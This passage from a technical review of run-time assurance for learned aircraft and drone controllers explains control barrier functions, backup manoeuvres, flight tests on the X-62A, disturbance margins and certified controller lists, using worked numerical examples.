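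The difficulty is finding a suitable h. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, looked for one for an aircraft controlled by its acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. The plain distance to the fence doesn't work, because its rate of change depends on the present velocity and none of the three commands can change that instantly. They therefore added the rate of change to the distance:

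h_e = h + (1/γ) dh/dt

where γ is a positive constant. With this function, a simulated aircraft accelerated and climbed to avoid another aircraft approaching from the right. In front of a vertical fence, however, the filter made the aircraft slow down and stop, which is safe on paper and impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft. The function includes the velocity but not the bank angle, so the filter never changed the roll command, and the aircraft couldn't turn without rolling.

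To solve this, they calculated a safe turn rate and subtracted from h_e a term that grows with the square of the difference between the actual and safe turn rates. Because rolling changes the turn rate, this term led the filter to use roll. In a simulation with another aircraft and a fence made of two geometric planes, the aircraft accelerated, climbed and turned left to avoid the traffic, then turned right and flew along the fence. Another version calculated a safe velocity and left the existing flight controller to follow it. This version also kept the aircraft safe and was simpler to design, but it needed larger control inputs.

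To handle the traffic and the fence together, Molnar and colleagues merged the separate functions into one. The minimum of several functions has corners where its derivative jumps, so they used a smooth approximation:

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + …)

The merged function is never above the true minimum, so it is conservative. It can fall below the minimum by up to (ln N)/κ, where N is the number of limits. With three limits and the value Molnar and colleagues used, κ = 0.007, the difference is 157 metres when all three are equally close. A larger κ reduces the error but makes the changes sharper. Merging the functions doesn't resolve conflicts between limits, and Molnar and colleagues say that finding the general conditions under which a merged function is valid is still an open problem.

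The filter used by Molnar and colleagues also does not guarantee that the aircraft can carry out its commands. For the drone, h_e would be d − v/γ. At a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, with γ = 1, h_e equals 5, which looks safe. With α = 1, however, the filter would require braking at 10 metres per second squared, twice what the drone can do. The stopping-distance function avoids this problem because it includes the braking limit. Molnar and colleagues instead tuned their filters until the commands in simulations were reasonable.

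They also tested the filter in a detailed simulation of the X-62A, flown by a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning to hold altitude, heading and speed. Although they had designed the filter with a much simpler model, it steered the aircraft clear of another one in its path. This is encouraging, but it covers only collision avoidance in simulation, and the parameters again needed tuning to avoid breaking limits that the filter did not enforce.

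### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

The backup method avoids the search for a formula. At each step, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. It accepts the state if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits throughout and ends in a known safe set. Singletary and colleagues express this as a single number:

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), the smallest h(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

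Here x_t is the simulated state after t seconds of the manoeuvre, T is the length of the simulation, and h_b is zero or positive in the known safe set. If h_I is zero or positive, the aircraft can get to safety by starting the manoeuvre now.

For the drone, the manoeuvre is braking and the known safe set is hovering inside the fence. Starting 30 metres from the fence at 15 metres per second, the simulated drone stops after 3 seconds with 7.5 metres to spare. If it needs half a second to tilt before it can brake, it travels another 7.5 metres and stops exactly at the fence. The simulation includes this delay automatically.

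One short simulation also takes far less computation than filling a grid with values for every possible state. Singletary and colleagues used the method on a quadrotor with 13 state variables, more than twice as many as a grid can handle. However, the admissible set is smaller, because it contains only the states from which this one manoeuvre can rescue the aircraft. A jet flying straight at a fence at 150 metres per second needs about 1.3 kilometres to turn parallel to it at a bank angle of 60 degrees, and 2.3 kilometres at 45 degrees, not counting the distance it covers while rolling. Choosing the gentler turn as the backup therefore reduces the usable airspace by about a kilometre.

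The final state of a backup manoeuvre needs as much care as the manoeuvre itself. The X-62A's backup was a level 180-degree turn, which would leave the jet flying away from the fence. This is enough for a single straight fence. In a closed area, the jet would eventually reach the opposite side, so the manoeuvre would have to end in something the jet can continue indefinitely, such as a circle that fits inside the area.

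### Blending the two commands

Using h_I in a quadratic program requires knowing how a small change in each state variable would alter the simulated manoeuvre. This calculation gets expensive for an aircraft with many state variables, so Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands instead:

u = (1 − λ)u_policy + λu_backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

The share of the backup command, λ, is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of margin and reaches 1 when h_I is zero. The aircraft then flies the backup manoeuvre, which by construction keeps it in the set. The constant β determines how near the edge the backup starts to have a noticeable effect.

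If β = 0.1 per metre for the drone and h_I is the remaining margin in metres, the backup has a 5% share at a margin of 30 metres and a 47% share at 7.5 metres. If the policy is holding its speed at 7.5 metres, the blended command brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, almost the same as the barrier filter with α = 1. But if the policy is accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, the blended command still accelerates the drone slightly towards the fence, whereas the barrier filter would brake at 2.5. The drone will still stop in time because the backup's share rises as the margin shrinks, but it will have to brake harder later.

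Blending is easy to compute and avoids sudden changes, which matters to a person on board. However, λ depends only on the state, not on the policy's command, so blending also alters harmless commands near the edge of the admissible set, which a barrier filter would leave unchanged.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending system, Guardrails, on the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, with 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot supplied the commands and was asked to try to break the limits.

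In the simplest test, the pilot pulled back hard, requesting far more than the 4 g limit. Guardrails restricted the command, but the measured load factor still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the real jet's response is more complicated than the simple lag in the model. Capping the command below 4 g would probably have prevented this.

In the altitude test, the pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the 22,700-foot ceiling and then tried to descend through the 18,700-foot floor. The jet stayed within both limits. The pilot always had some control because λ remained below 1, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot turned back from a limit.

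In the fence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails' commands began to differ markedly from the pilot's, and the jet banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about another 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but with λ close to 1, the jet barely responded.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so the jet would reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the jet to about 60 degrees while commanding between 1 and 3 g to keep it above the floor. In another, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so the 4 g limit left almost no load factor to spare for a climb. When the jet later reached the floor during a second run at the fence, the pilot pulled up hard, and Guardrails held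 the load factor command to 4 g. In the longest test, the pilot tried repeatedly for ten minutes to break the limits, and the jet stayed inside the fence and above the floor.

Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, counting the small load-factor overshoots as minor. This is strong evidence that the method works on a real, fast aircraft. A pilot trying to break the limits is also in some ways a harder test than a policy carrying out its task. But a learned policy can change its commands many times a second, in ways that no pilot would, and these flights did not test that. Some of the tests also led to rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails neither controlled nor limited. A pilot was on board to deal with such problems, and one of the combined tests ended when the pilot took over.

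### Learning when to switch

Another approach is to train the switch as well. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) does this for a simulated six-rotor drone. The fallback was to turn off the motors and open a parachute, so the switch could be used only once per flight. The reward was −1 for leaving the fence, −c (with c between 0 and 1) for opening the parachute, and 0 otherwise. Roughly, opening the parachute gives the higher expected reward when the chance of leaving the fence is greater than c, so the designer can trade safety against interrupted missions by changing c.

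The simulation had more than 250 variables, but the rule used a weighted sum of only nine features: three distances to the fence, three speeds, two wind speeds and whether the parachute was already open. Lazarus and colleagues avoided a deep neural network because the switch has to be easy to verify.

At first, the drone opened its parachute in every training episode. Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions, and a single random action could end the mission. If the algorithm acts at random in 1% of steps and half of those actions open the parachute, fewer than 1% of 1,000-step flights finish without opening it. The researchers solved this by first fitting the weights to flights controlled by a simpler rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the fence.

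The random winds in the simulation were set so that about a quarter of flights would leave the fenced area without protection. The learned rule consistently gave a better trade-off between staying inside and opening the parachute than the fixed distance did. This is plausible, since a drone flying along a fence needs less protection than one flying towards it. But the rule came with no guarantee, and the simulated parachute only slowed the descent, while a real one would also drift with the wind. The work is now mostly of historical interest.

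Miller and colleagues later trained a switching rule with a stronger theoretical basis. They proved that if the penalty for breaking a limit is large enough, the best-scoring rule is safe whenever a safe rule exists. The penalty is r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where r_max is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. In their experiments, they replaced n with the number of steps in an episode. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500.

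A finite penalty can set a hard limit in their basic model, despite the earlier point that none does, because the model has no randomness and a rule either breaks the limit or doesn't. With randomness, they have to divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path, which can make it enormous. The proof also applies only to the best possible rule, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues therefore evaluated the rule after each round of training and chose among the versions that had been safe.

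Their results show how much a cautious rule can limit the use of an untrusted controller. In a simple vehicle-following task, a rule based on reachability let the controller drive only 12% to 19% of the time, while the learned rule allowed 54% to 72% with no violations. In a three-dimensional task with a lead aircraft and obstacles, the reachability rule allowed about 65% and the learned rule 86% to 89%. But in a two-dimensional task with an obstacle, the reachability rule allowed more than 76% and the learned rule only about half.

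### When the protection causes trouble

Unnecessary takeovers are a nuisance at best. Guardrails began to act fairly far from the altitude floor, and in the simulation with traffic and a fence, Molnar and colleagues' filter never stopped intervening, because the aircraft's original route crossed the fence. If interventions are constant, an operator may be tempted to turn the protection off. The trusted software may also be doing much of the flying, which leaves little reason to have a learned policy.

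Interventions can also interfere with safe behaviour. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways of protecting learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Both use the same worst-case estimate of the situation. Using a barrier function to correct the policy's commands produced no measurable improvement in safety. Giving the policy the estimate as an input, without correcting its commands, reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%. The barrier condition covered only one step at a time, so the filter overrode multi-step avoidance manoeuvres the policy had learned.

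This is a valid argument against filtering commands when the policy is already good at avoiding danger. But changing the policy's inputs instead makes safety depend on the policy responding well, which run-time assurance is mainly meant to avoid. An assurer who can't justify trusting the policy to respond well still needs to limit its commands, preferably with a method that predicts more than one step ahead.

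Simplex can also cause oscillation. A policy that keeps heading for the fence can repeatedly regain control as soon as the backup has restored a little margin, then lose it at the next check. The usual remedy is to return control only when the margin is clearly larger than the one that triggered the switch. Blending doesn't eliminate oscillation. When the X-62A's pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, λ fluctuated and the jet bounced gently up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they decided that the pilot's authority was more important, a reason that largely doesn't apply to unmanned aircraft.

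Requiring extra margin before handing control back to the policy can also leave the drone stuck. Full braking keeps h constant, so a drone that switches with 3 metres of margin stops and hovers 3 metres from the fence. If the policy regains control only at 5 metres, the drone will stay at 3 metres until its battery runs low. The backup that Singletary and colleagues used for their quadrotor avoids this by moving the drone away from the fence until it reaches a set distance.

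NASA's flight tests show how a fallback can block a mission. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues flew an eight-rotor drone with a conventional autopilot among virtual buildings and crowds. In 61 flights their system only recorded what it would have done, and in 54 later flights it could intervene. Its three fallbacks were to hover, fly to an assigned landing place, or land immediately. Coming within 50 feet of a building triggered a hover. This prevented a collision, but the planned route still went past the building, so the drone could not continue by itself. After each intervention, the pilot took control, flew past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight.

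Their fallbacks had other weaknesses. When several hazards occurred together, the system chose the most urgent response, and on one flight it ordered an immediate landing because the drone was over a dense virtual crowd. A controlled descent is better than a fall, but it would still endanger the people below. The fallbacks were also modes of the same commercial autopilot the system was supervising. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, trusted controller in case the autopilot failed.

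A better backup would get the aircraft past the hazard. Slagel and colleagues prove that one such backup is safe when two drones meet head-on. It moves its drone sideways while keeping the same forward speed, and returns control to the untrusted controller once the drones have passed each other. To keep the drones at least 15 metres apart, the monitor must switch to the backup when they are still about 91 metres apart. This figure assumes that both fly at up to 15 metres per second, that the drone using the backup can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, and that the monitor checks ten times a second. The proof also assumes that the other drone continues straight ahead, so the guarantee no longer holds if that drone dodges to the same side.

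## When the aircraft differs from the model

The fence calculations so far have assumed that the drone brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared as soon as the software commands it to, and the proof that it stops in time depends on that assumption. If an ageing battery reduces braking by 10%, to 4.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 225/9 = 25 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, instead of 22.5. If the command also takes 0.2 seconds to take effect, the drone travels another 3 metres before it starts to slow, for a total of 28 metres. A monitor that switches to full braking 22.5 metres from the fence would let this drone cross it at about 7 metres per second and stop 5.5 metres outside.

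A filter based on a control barrier function copes better with weak brakes because it starts braking earlier and keeps recalculating. With α = 1 and a policy that holds its speed, it begins to slow the drone 37.5 metres from the fence. If every braking command produces 10% less deceleration than the model predicts, and there is no delay, the drone ends up about 0.3 metres outside the fence, compared with 2.5 metres for the monitor that switches late. Even so, the filter was supposed to prevent any crossing.

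### What the guarantee assumes

Designers simplify aircraft models so that the software can run them quickly and they can prove things about them. The model behind the Guardrails tests on the X-62A treats the jet as a point mass, sets its angle of attack and sideslip to zero, and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the assurances are "predicated on the choice of model", but point out that similar filters have worked on drones and walking robots with even cruder models. The small load-factor overshoots in their own flights were a good result for such a simple model. Strong wind could matter more. A jet flying straight at a fence at 150 metres per second takes about 14 seconds to turn parallel to it at 60 degrees of bank. In that time, a wind of 15 metres per second towards the fence would carry the jet about 200 metres closer than a windless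 model predicts at the start of the turn.

The filter also relies on measurements of the aircraft's position and speed. An error in the measured distance to the fence has the same effect as moving the fence by that amount. An error in speed causes a proportionally larger error in the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. If the aircraft is flying at 15 metres per second and its sensors report 14, the software calculates a stopping distance of 19.6 metres, which is almost 3 metres too short.

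When there is other traffic, the filter relies on information about aircraft it doesn't control. Deng, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *TRUST-UP*, use barrier functions to keep pursuing drones clear of obstacles, their targets and one another. Their method assumes that every pursuer has synchronised estimates of the states it needs, and that the speeds and accelerations of the others stay below fixed bounds. If two drones are closing at 30 metres per second and one position report is half a second old, the filter uses a separation that is 15 metres too large. The method allows for sensor faults, but it represents them as known functions multiplied by unknown constants, and the errors from a faulty receiver may not fit this form. Deng and colleagues tested the method in simulation.

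Actuator limits can also leave the filter with no acceptable command. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) proves that a simplified quadrotor at fixed altitude stays in its safe set as long as the filter's optimisation problem has a solution at every step. Under tight acceleration limits, the problem may have no solution. Suppose weak brakes have let the inspection drone's h fall to −1 at 10 metres per second. With α = 1, the filter now requires braking at 5.5 metres per second squared, more than the drone was supposed to have. The designer must decide beforehand what the software should do in that case, and the obvious choice is to brake as hard as possible.

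A filter that intervenes only as much as necessary can also leave very little room for error. In the paper's simulations, the smallest clearances between drone and obstacle were 0.000 to 0.001 metres. That counts as success in simulation, but a real drone could hit the obstacle because its satellite receiver can be wrong by a metre or more.

When there is a delay, the filter corrects a command for a state the aircraft has already left. *Readiness Barrier Functions* (2026) analyses this for multirotors with more actuators than they need, using a filter that preserves a minimum reserve of control authority. Raising that minimum restores the original guarantee, but only if the increase fits within the reserve the aircraft normally has. The safety margin at the fence is limited in a similar way. If the mission requires the drone to fly towards the fence at 15 metres per second until it is 30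 metres away, it has 7.5 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance, which covers a delay of up to half a second. With a longer delay, any margin large enough to keep the drone inside the fence would prevent it from flying the mission.

Designers can also make the filter predict beyond the delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) tests this on a simple simulated system with a position and a speed, whose commands take effect one step late. The reference position was 5, beyond the limit of 4. When the filter's prediction horizon was longer than the delay, the system stayed within its limits and so didn't reach the reference. The designer needs to know only an upper bound on the delay, not its exact value. The theory covers linear systems, so for the sideways flight of a two-rotor aircraft the paper first uses a control architecture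 that separates the motion into linear parts.

Finally, many barrier proofs treat the filter as running continuously, while a flight computer runs it at intervals. The monitor's switching distance of 25.6 metres was based on ten checks a second. If an overloaded processor runs only two checks a second, the monitor should switch at about 38.8 metres, so one still set to 25.6 metres would switch about 13 metres too late.

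Slow sampling can also make the aircraft jitter, which engineers call chattering, near states where a command has no immediate effect on h. The filter can do nothing in those states, and the correction it requires can change abruptly nearby. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) reduces chattering in quadrotor experiments by using several barrier functions together, and derives an upper bound on the time between samples. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) reports flying a real quadrotor with a new safe set, chosen so that commands always affect the barrier functions. The chattering disappeared, but the quadrotor still left the new set briefly before the filter brought it back. The paper suggests that the cause was a mismatch with the model or too long a sampling time. The new set also excluded a large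 part of the original one.

### Margins and their price

The standard remedy is to assume the worst within stated bounds. For the fence, the required distance becomes

d = v²/(2(a − w)) + vτ + ε

where a is now the weakest braking the drone might have, w is the strongest acceleration that wind might cause towards the fence, τ is the longest delay and ε is the largest position error. For a general barrier function, designers add a margin σ to the condition:

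dh/dt ≥ −αh + σ

Here dh/dt is the rate the model predicts, and σ is the most by which the disturbance could make h fall faster than that.

The margin leaves the drone less room to fly. The table below applies the margin to a square site 100 metres wide, adding one allowance at a time. The last column gives the area in which the drone may fly at 15 metres per second in any direction.

| Allowances | Distance needed (m) | Usable area (m²) |
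|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 3,025 |
| 10% weaker braking | 25 | 2,500 |
| Also a delay of 0.2 s | 28 | 1,936 |
| Also wind worth 1 m/s² | 35.1 | 883 |
| Also a position error of 2 m | 37.1 | 661 |

With all four allowances, the drone loses 78% of the area it could otherwise use at that speed. The designer can recover the lost area by making the drone fly slower. At 10 metres per second the same allowances require only 18.3 metres, which leaves about 4,000 square metres, more than the drone had at 15 metres per second with no margin. Flying slower is probably the best answer for an inspection drone, but it is less useful for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to fly fast enough to stay up.

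Adding the worst cases together is pessimistic, since the weakest battery, the strongest gust and the largest position error will rarely coincide. But if the designer picks smaller bounds to reduce the margin, the guarantee fails whenever the real disturbance exceeds them. With a margin, the model does not have to be exact, but its error must stay within the bounds, which flight data can help to check.

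### Learning the disturbance in flight

Most flights never meet the worst case, so the software could measure the disturbance during flight and use a smaller margin when conditions are calm. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) tried this by flying a Crazyflie 2.1, a small research quadrotor, through a narrowing artificial canyon in a laboratory. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone about, more strongly where the canyon was narrower.

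At each step, the software subtracts the state that a simple model predicted from the measured state and treats the difference as the disturbance. A regression model uses recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps. The assumed bounds on the disturbance are the predicted mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

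The software then calculates all the states the drone could reach under the policy's proposed command and any disturbance within those bounds. It represents them as zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat sides that are quick to compute with. The software allows the command if the drone would not touch an obstacle in any of these states and could return from all of them to where it is now. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over for that step, and the policy doesn't learn from that step.

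A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so poor state estimates were not a problem. Inside the canyon, the drone's target moved forward 5 centimetres at a time, once the drone had settled and at least ten seconds had passed since the last move. The team made five flights with the learned bounds and five with fixed worst-case bounds. In the canyon, the check accepted an average of 63.1% of the policy's actions with the learned bounds, compared with 24.99% with the fixed ones. The conventional controller took over for long stretches in the narrow part with the fixed bounds, but its interventions were mostly isolated with the learned ones.

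This is good evidence that fixed bounds can be much stricter than necessary. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the percentage measures how permissive the check was, not how often it was right. The policy was also fairly easy to supervise, because it was trained in slow, careful flight to minimize the difference between its commands and those of the conventional controller, which was also its backup.

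If the learned bound is too small, the check can accept a command that takes the drone to a state from which it can't safely return. The safety argument relies on the drone starting in a safe state and on each accepted command taking it only to states from which it can get back, so one wrong bound can invalidate the argument. The backup might not save the drone either, because Hadjiloizou and colleagues designed it for a model with no disturbance.

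Suppose the drone's brakes work as modelled and the fixed bound allows for a wind disturbance of 1 metre per second squared. The drone must then start braking 28.1 metres from the fence. After several calm minutes, the software has learned a bound of 0.2 metres per second squared, which lets the drone wait until it is 23.4 metres away. If the full gust arrives as it brakes, the drone stops 4.7 metres outside the fence, the same distance by which the learned bound delayed braking.

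If the disturbance were Gaussian and independent from one step to the next, 0.27% of values would fall outside the three-standard-deviation bounds. At the experiment's 50 steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds on each axis. Most would do no harm, because they are small and the drone is rarely at the very edge of its safe set. Larger disturbances are a greater concern. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their method does not cover a person abruptly pushing the drone, though they expect they could extend it to wind gusts.

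*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) addresses abrupt changes. Its filter has a bank of candidate models with, for example, different winds and payloads, and scores each by how well it has predicted the last few steps. The filter keeps every model whose score is within a set tolerance of the best and chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them. A tolerance of zero leaves only the best-fitting model, while a very large tolerance keeps the whole bank, which is the same as using fixed worst-case bounds.

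Keeping several models makes sense because recent data may not distinguish between them. Flight at constant speed provides almost no information about how hard a drone can brake, so models with strong and weak braking fit the data equally well. A filter that keeps only one could easily choose the strong-braking model when the drone's braking is weak, and the error might not show until the drone tried to stop at the fence.

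In simulations with sudden wind reversals and an unknown payload, the filter was safe and reached the goal from every random starting point, while the other adaptive and robust filters succeeded in between 0% and 88% of runs. The team also flew a Crazyflie in wind and with a swinging payload that it abruptly released. The proof requires the bank to contain at least one model no more optimistic than reality, and the tolerance to be large enough to retain that model. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a large enough tolerance exists if the bank contains such a model, but the filter can't calculate the smallest one in flight, so they chose theirs by experiment. An assurer can fall back on the full bank, but this gives up the room that adaptation was meant to recover.

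### When adaptation works against the filter

In these designs the filter adapts. If the controller also adapts, it can respond to the filter's corrections as if they were a fault in the aircraft. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulation.

The conventional baseline controller uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control-surface deflections that should produce the desired motion. A policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts for errors in that model. It compares the aircraft's response with the one the baseline controller would produce if the model were perfect, and updates its estimates of the aerodynamic errors. A safety filter then limits roll and pitch to 30 degrees and restricts the rotation rates.

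Suppose the controller commands a roll acceleration of 20 degrees per second squared, but the filter allows only 5 because the aircraft is near its roll limit. The aircraft achieves 4 because its ailerons are slightly weaker than modelled. The real modelling error is 1, but the adaptive part of the controller measures the shortfall from the original command, which is 16. It therefore estimates that the ailerons are very weak and commands more roll, which the filter again blocks. The estimates get worse as this continues, and they are still wrong when the aircraft moves away from the limit and the filter stops intervening.

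The solution, pseudo-control hedging, comes from earlier work on actuators that reach their limits. The software calculates how much acceleration the filter's correction removed:

v_h = g(x)(u_requested − u_applied)

where g(x) converts control deflections into accelerations according to the model. It subtracts v_h from the reference response. In the example, v_h is 15, so the reference drops from 20 to 5 and the adaptive part sees only the real error of 1. It can keep learning about the ailerons while the filter is active, without trying to overcome the filter.

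Raguse and colleagues trained the policy for 130 million steps and tested it on a flight with changes of heading, altitude and speed. At about 35 and 65 seconds, the guidance commands would have taken the aircraft beyond its limits, so the filter intervened. Without hedging, the estimates of the aerodynamic errors grew until they reached the limits the designers had set. With hedging, they didn't, and the aircraft followed its commands accurately whenever they were safe. One simulated scenario is weak evidence that the method works in general, but the equations give a reason to expect that it does, since the filter's correction cancels out of the adaptation error.

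Their filter also uses a disturbance observer, which estimates the disturbance (the total model error) from the measured rotation, so the filter needs a margin only for the error in that estimate. Once the estimate has settled, its error is at most the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the disturbance, expressed as an angular acceleration, can change by at most 20 degrees per second squared each second and the gain is 10 per second, a margin of 2 degrees per second squared is enough, however large the disturbance is. But a sudden change, such as a control surface jamming, can exceed any reasonable bound on that rate, and the margin is then too small until the estimate catches up.

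### The YFQ-42A crash

Run-time assurance relies on a layer that engineers trust, usually because it is conventional software. Such a layer can fail too, as the April 2026 loss of the YFQ-42A shows. A joint review by the Air Force and General Atomics traced the loss to the autopilot's miscalculation for weight and centre of gravity.

The Aviationist (2026) reported just after the crash that nobody outside the investigation knew whether a person or autonomous software had been in control. Software was a possibility because the type had flown with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick autonomy software in February. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is separate from this mission software, the "AI pilot" that selects the manoeuvres for the autopilot to fly. The review placed the fault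 in the autopilot. Nothing in the published accounts, including the company president's interview with Trimble, suggests that any part of the autopilot was learned, so the crash is not evidence against learned controllers.

The YFQ-42A case is evidence about model errors. To produce 4 g, an inversion autopilot of this kind multiplies the desired acceleration by the aircraft's mass to find the lift it needs. If the aircraft is 10% lighter than the software assumes, the same lift produces 4.4 g. An error in the centre of gravity changes how strongly the aircraft pitches in response to its controls, and can make it unstable. It isn't clear from the public statements whether the YFQ-42A's software received wrong figures or used correct ones wrongly, so we can't tell which kind of check would have caught the error.

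General Atomics changed the software, and Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reports that flights resumed on 20 May. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force officer responsible for buying fighters, told Defense One that the response validated an approach of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That policy is defensible for an uncrewed prototype at a desert airfield, where the crash injured no one, but it would be a poor one for the backup controller of a drone already flying over people, because the backup has to work the first time the learned policy fails.

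The new autopilot had made so few flights that they gave little reason to trust it. More flights with the same loading might not have helped much, since an error in weight or balance may appear only when the fuel or payload changes. A separate monitor would help only if it obtained the weight independently, because a monitor that used the autopilot's wrong figure would approve the resulting wrong commands.

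## Building the limits into the controller

The safety filters described so far correct a policy that can output any command. Engineers can instead design the policy so that every command it can output keeps the aircraft in the admissible set. The aircraft would then stay within its limits throughout training, even when the network's weights were still random, and training would only affect how well the aircraft does its job.

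Engineers can build in the limits by letting the policy choose from a list of controllers they have certified in advance. They can also offer it only actions formally proven to stay within the limits, or give the network a final layer that moves each command to the nearest permitted one. These designs still depend on a model of the aircraft, so if the model is wrong, they can fail in much the same way as a filter does.

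### Choosing from a list of certified controllers

Many conventional flight controllers multiply each error (in position, speed and so on) by a fixed number, called the gain, and add up the results. High gains correct errors quickly, while low gains give smoother flight and usually tolerate delays better. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) proposed a learned policy that switches between sets of gains during flight but never commands the motors itself.

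The certificate for each set of gains is a Lyapunov function, a single number V that measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be:

V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z is a list of 14 errors. Twelve are errors in position, velocity, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration along three axes, and the other two concern the heading. P is a fixed matrix of weights. If V can't rise once it reaches some value ρ, then a flight that starts with V below ρ never exceeds it. The designer chooses ρ so that every error is within its limit whenever V ≤ ρ.

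In this first version, from April 2026, each controller had its own P. This proves that each controller is safe by itself, but not that the policy can safely switch between them. Suppose there are only two errors, x and y. Controller A never lets x² + 4y² rise, and controller B never lets 4x² + y² rise. Starting at x = 0 and y = 1, controller A can move the errors to x = 2 and y = 0, because x² + 4y² is 4 at both points. If the policy then switches to B, the errors can move to x = 0 and y = 4, because 4x² + y² is 16 at both points. Each switch can therefore double the error, even though each controller keeps its own formula from rising while it is active.

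A second paper in September, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, fixed this by requiring one P for the whole list:

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for every controller i

The matrix Aᵢ describes how the errors change under controller i, and Q sets the minimum rate at which V falls. Because V is the same for every controller, the order of switching no longer matters. The proof also covers a moving target, as long as the fourth derivative of the planned path stays below a bound.

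The policy picks one of the 81 listed controllers every 0.1 seconds. To test the certificate, Tsai and colleagues simulated 700 flights that started with V between 5% and 90% of ρ. Some used a single fixed controller, some used trained policies, and some switched between controllers at random. V never exceeded ρ. The random switching is the most useful part of the test because it shows what happens when the policy has learned nothing.

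The benefit of learning was too small for most operators to add a neural network to their aircraft. After a flight of about a metre, the typical hovering error was 13.3 millimetres with the middle controller on the list and 10.9 with the learned policy. The aircraft also arrived about a hundredth of a second sooner with the learned policy.

Requiring a shared certificate also limits how much the controllers can differ. The controllers on the certified list respond up to 20% slower or faster than the middle one. When Tsai and colleagues tried a range from 40% slower to 60% faster, all 81 controllers were stable individually, but the search for a shared P failed. A different kind of certificate might still exist. In this hovering task, the policy with the wider list was slightly less accurate than the one with the narrower list, but a drone that has to both hover gently and dodge sharply might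 need the wider range.

A list also has to be coarse, because this type of network needs a separate output for each controller. The 81 entries correspond to three options for each of four quantities. Five options each would make 625 controllers, and ten would make 10,000.

The certificate limits how far the drone can stray from its planned path. If it allows a position error of half a metre, the planned path must stay at least half a metre inside any fence. The certificate also assumes that the motors never reach their limits and that the model is exact. The controllers invert that model, as the YFQ-42A's autopilot did, so a wrong mass would invalidate the proof.

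Further simulations covered conditions outside the proof. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, every flight using the certified list was safe, compared with only 2% of those using the wider list. The difference may be due more to the gains than to the certificate, since the wider list includes faster controllers, which usually tolerate less delay. At 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe.

### Choosing from proved actions

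A proof can also permit or forbid individual actions, depending on the aircraft's state. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced a method of this kind in 2018 called Justified Speculative Control. The engineer first writes down the actions the controller may take, the conditions for each, and the equations of motion. A theorem prover then helps to establish a statement of this form:

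init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", it will be safe after it chooses a permitted action ("ctrl") and moves according to the equations ("plant") any number of times. The proof doesn't establish which permitted action is best, so that is left to the learning algorithm.

Suppose the inspection drone is flying towards a fence at 15 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds it can choose to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, hold its speed, or brake at the same rate. The proof would permit an action only if the drone could take it for 0.1 seconds and still stop before the fence. Accelerating requires at least 25.6 metres to the fence, holding speed 24 metres and braking 22.5. At 25 metres the policy can choose between holding speed and braking, and at 23 metres it can only brake. Random exploration is safe too, because the algorithm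 picks only from the permitted actions.

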